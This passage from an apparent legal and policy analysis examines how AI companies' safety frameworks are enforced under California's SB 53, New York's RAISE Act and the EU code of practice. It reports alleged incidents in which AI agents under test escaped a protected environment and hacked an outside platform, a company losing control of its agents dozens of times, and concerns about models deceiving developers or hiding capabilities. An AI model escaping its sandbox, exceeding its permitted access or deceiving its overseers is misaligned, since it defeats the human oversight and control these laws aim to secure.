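The groups rely instead on the companies' warnings about AI. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. They also allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked an outside platform, and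 that OpenAI took days to notice.

The warnings are good evidence that the companies' leaders foresaw severe harm, but weaker evidence that the companies are breaking the law now. Amodei was estimating how AI will turn out for the world, not the danger of a particular Claude model, and Altman's remark is more than ten years old. The groups have a clearer legal basis for objecting to hacking, which existing laws restrict, than for objecting to building very intelligent AI, which no California statute plainly forbids.

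Using the warnings this way could also discourage executives from giving them, much as Ramakrishnan feared that negligence suits would discourage companies from writing detailed safety frameworks. But it would be strange to ignore the admissions, since few people know more about the risks than these executives.

Bot Mutiny reported that Meta declined to comment on the suit and that the other companies did not immediately respond. As of November 13, none of the companies had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is weaker against an order covering several leading companies, but it still applies to their competitors abroad.

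### How the obstacles compare

| | Musk | Delaware and California | Florida | The four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Claimed it as a donor | Supervise charities | Authorised by state consumer law | Must have lost money or property |
| Timing | Too late | California's terms last until both sides end them | Pending; the pledge's four years end in July 2027 | Pending; they want a halt before a catastrophe |
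| Definite promise | Uncertain | Signed terms, mostly about who decides | A percentage, with no agreed way to calculate it | Their theory doesn't need one |
| Remedy | Money for the non-profit; new leadership | Probably an order to comply | Penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation; damages; an injunction | A halt to development |

Proposition 64's loss requirement could be a serious obstacle for the four groups. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court made the requirement easier for organisations to meet. It held that an organisation can qualify if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending is not just for the lawsuit. For example, a group that already worked on children's online safety might point to the cost of helping families deal with chatbots. That cost would be harder to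 connect to the development of unreleased models.

The groups and Musk also asked for remedies that a judge would hesitate to grant. Removing a company's leaders or halting an industry's research would affect many people who are not in court, and a judge would have to supervise the order for years. Enforcing California's memorandum would be much less drastic, because a judge could order OpenAI to restore a power it had taken from the safety committee.

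Deciding when to sue is especially hard when a company has several years to keep its promise. The company may argue that an early suit is premature, but waiting risks missing the filing deadline. Suppose a researcher joined OpenAI in 2023 because of the 20 percent pledge and first learned of the shortages when Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and spoke publicly in May 2024. California generally allows three years to sue for fraud after discovering it, so the researcher would have until May 2027, but OpenAI could argue that it had until July 2027 to provide the computing power.

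## California's frontier AI law: a company's own safety framework made enforceable

Musk, Florida and the four non-profits all relied on laws written for other purposes. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, deals directly with AI companies' safety plans. A large developer that departs from its own published framework breaks the law even if it misled nobody and caused no harm.

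### What the law requires

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer needs a framework only if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory with an equally dangerous model does not need one.

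A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reducing that risk, using outside assessors, and managing the risks of using its models internally.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. A promise to protect teenagers from harmful chatbot conversations would usually fall outside this definition.

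The law bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making one about their compliance with their frameworks. But the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so California would probably have to use another statute against a small developer that broke the first rule.

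The ban exempts statements made in good faith, but only if the company also had reasonable grounds for them. An executive who sincerely repeats an assurance that nobody has checked might therefore fall outside the exception. This makes the ban easier to violate than the rule against promissory fraud, but less strict than the FTC's deception test, which has no exception for honest mistakes.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

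### A skipped test

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will spend two weeks testing whether each new model can help someone make a pathogen. A competitor is about to release its own model, so the developer cancels the test and releases its model first.

The company violates SB 53 as soon as it releases the model without running the test. The Attorney General must prove that the framework required the test for this model and that the company didn't run it. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the promise or that the biologists would have found anything, whereas a negligence claim would probably fail without that proof. Good intentions are no defence, because the good-faith exception covers only statements.

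When it releases the model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. If it claims that the biologists tested the model, it makes a false statement, which is a second violation. If it doesn't mention outside evaluators, it has probably failed to publish a compliant report. If it admits that it cancelled the test, it avoids both problems but gives the Attorney General evidence of the original violation.

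The statute doesn't explain how to count violations. If one skipped test is one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million, which may be much less than the company gains by releasing first. Counting users, as the New Mexico jurors did in the Meta cases, would fit badly because the company's offence is failing to run a test, whether or not it misled anyone.

The company could have avoided the first violation by removing the test from its framework before the release. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. Read literally, this might let it drop a test, release the model and tell the public almost a month later. The Attorney General could argue that the company must comply with its published framework until it publishes a new one. That seems the better reading, since otherwise nobody outside the company could know which rules applied on the day of a release.

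Outsiders would rarely learn about a cancelled test on their own. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

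People hurt by the untested model could not claim the penalty, but SB 53 leaves their other legal rights intact. They might invoke section 669 of California's Evidence Code, under which courts presume negligence if a defendant violated a statute and so caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. It is uncertain whether the presumption applies to a test the company chose for itself. The victims would still have to prove that the test would have prevented their injuries.

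### The dispute over OpenAI's coding model

A public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. In its safety report, OpenAI wrote more tentatively that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level but was treating it as if it had.

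Fortune (2026) reported that, under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model rated high until it has put safeguards in place. OpenAI listed several, including automated monitoring and a programme that limits advanced capabilities to trusted users. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI lacked safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

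OpenAI denied violating the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said its framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown that ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

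The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has no definitive test for this ability and relies on proxies and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous.

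A judge would have to decide how to read the framework, and SB 53 gives little guidance. Contract law often resolves an ambiguity against the party that wrote the document, which would hurt OpenAI. But courts are also reluctant to penalise a company for breaking a rule that didn't clearly forbid its conduct, so OpenAI might avoid a penalty if its reading is reasonable. However, a company could then protect itself by writing its framework unclearly and explaining it after each release.

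If OpenAI's "clarification" changed what the framework required, the company had to publish the modified framework and a justification. Otherwise, a court could give the explanation little weight and interpret the original wording for itself.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It had not announced a case over the release by that November, when it sued OpenAI over a different matter.

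### The case California brought instead

The November suit concerns the July escape that the four non-profits also cite. In that escape, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the suit on November 16.

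Several allegations in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* resemble breaches of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

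But the complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support the unfair competition claim. It may also have chosen these statutes because SB 53's penalty section provides only for a fine, while a court can use the Unfair Competition Law to order a company to change how it works. California is asking for such an order, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

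SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most types of incident are reportable only if they involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can also be reportable, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. KQED took this exception to cover OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability and wasn't trying to make its models deceive it. Even if the exception didn't apply, the state would have to show that the models had used deception and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

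The gap concerns incident reports. OpenAI could still be liable under SB 53 if its published framework promised a form of monitoring that it didn't carry out. Breaking an internal policy that isn't in the framework would not be enough for liability.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act much closer to California's law.

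Under the current version of the act, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies must register with the state by January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect.

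New York's main addition is two offices to supervise the companies. One belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which runs the registration system and will oversee incident reports. The other is an enforcement unit that Attorney General Letitia James announced on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes the unit's purpose as protecting residents' privacy as well as their safety.

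These offices are new and may take time to become effective. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September. Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which would go beyond holding companies to their own plans. Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three states' laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

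### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers whether or not they have promised anything. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models posing "systemic risk" in the EU have had to test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

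The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to explain how companies could meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. A company that declines has the same duties and has to show by other adequate means that it meets them. A signatory that breaks the code doesn't automatically violate the act, but it can no longer rely on the code to show compliance, and the Commission can consider its commitments under the code when setting a fine.

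In the safety chapter, signatories agree to write and follow a safety framework, and to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company chooses many of its own thresholds, but it must justify its choices to a regulator that can reject its reasoning. In California, the Attorney General mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework.

| | California | New York | European Union |
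|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Source of the duty | The company's own framework, which it must publish and follow | Similar to California | The AI Act; the code is one way to comply |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days for first reports |
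| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a separate oversight office | European Commission |

A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $1.5 billion in fines in Europe, equal to 1,500 maximum penalties in California.

### Attempts to override state law

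SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, the executive order that called for the FTC's policy statement also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law like SB 53 conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

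Only Congress could settle the matter quickly. Barmann noted that a broad federal AI bill had not passed despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Companies might also argue that compulsory publication violates their freedom of speech. xAI has made that argument against another California law, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj, a commentator on AI law, warned that companies could use the same arguments against other transparency rules. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the training-data law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

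*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a stronger precedent for the companies. The Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined hate speech and other contested categories, because that forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A company describing how it tests its own product is mostly stating facts, so SB 53 should be easier to defend. The state would have a harder time defending a rule that made companies say how dangerous they think AI is.

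### Would companies promise less?

The main policy objection to enforcing safety promises is that companies will respond by promising less. A cautious lawyer would replace the two-week test by outside biologists with "we consult independent experts where appropriate", which is almost impossible to violate. Liability for careless safety work raises a similar worry that companies will do less research, but weakening a framework is easier because the company only has to edit it.

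Some evidence is consistent with this. Anthropic keeps the framework it publishes under SB 53 separate from its more ambitious voluntary policy, and it now describes its aims in the voluntary policy as goals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment that KQED reported. Meta's refusal to sign the European code is more direct evidence, since the company gave legal uncertainty as a reason.

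But competition could explain much of the retreat, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for dropping its promise to pause. Pausing also becomes more expensive as models approach the point at which the company said it would stop. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in early 2025, months before SB 53 became law. OpenAI's disputed wording also seems to date from its April 2025 framework, so SB 53 probably didn't cause the ambiguity.

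Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but added a schedule for publishing risk reports, which is easy to check. If fear of liability were the main reason companies drop promises, they should be removing the ones that are easiest to check, so this change looks more like a response to competition. Anthropic's use of separate documents, however, looks more like legal caution. Liability may therefore affect where companies put their promises and how they word them, while competition has more influence on what they are willing to do.

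A better test would compare how frameworks changed at developers just above and just below California's $500 million threshold. Both groups face competition, but only the larger companies face penalties for breaking a framework. There may be too few companies near the threshold to learn much yet.

Compulsory publication answers part of the objection. Under the older rules, a company could avoid most liability for broken promises by not making any. A large developer in California must now address all ten subjects, and customers, journalists and competitors can compare its answers. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of a specific violation because OpenAI had published a specific plan.

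SB 53 doesn't prevent a company from publishing a weak plan. The law requires a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment, for example, but sets no minimum number of tests. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law amounted to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), one of the main decisions still to make is how much detail California should expect in frameworks.

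A legal minimum would limit how far companies could retreat from their promises. Legislators could require outside testing for a short list of dangers and let companies promise more if they wished, but the list could soon be out of date. Ziosi defends the California approach partly for this reason, arguing that it produces the evidence legislators need before they write stricter rules.

In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI asked California for stricter minimum requirements. It wanted the law to make companies monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and strengthen their cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted the head of an AI company who thought such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had another reason to look cooperative, since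 its models had hacked Hugging Face the month before. Still, the request suggests that companies may accept costly obligations more readily when their rivals must meet them too.

Even with a minimum standard, companies would still have an incentive to cut any promises that went beyond it. Courts can reduce that incentive because SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation. A judge could impose a small penalty on a company that ran an unusually demanding test two weeks late and disclosed the delay, and a penalty close to the maximum on one that skipped a basic test and claimed to have run it.
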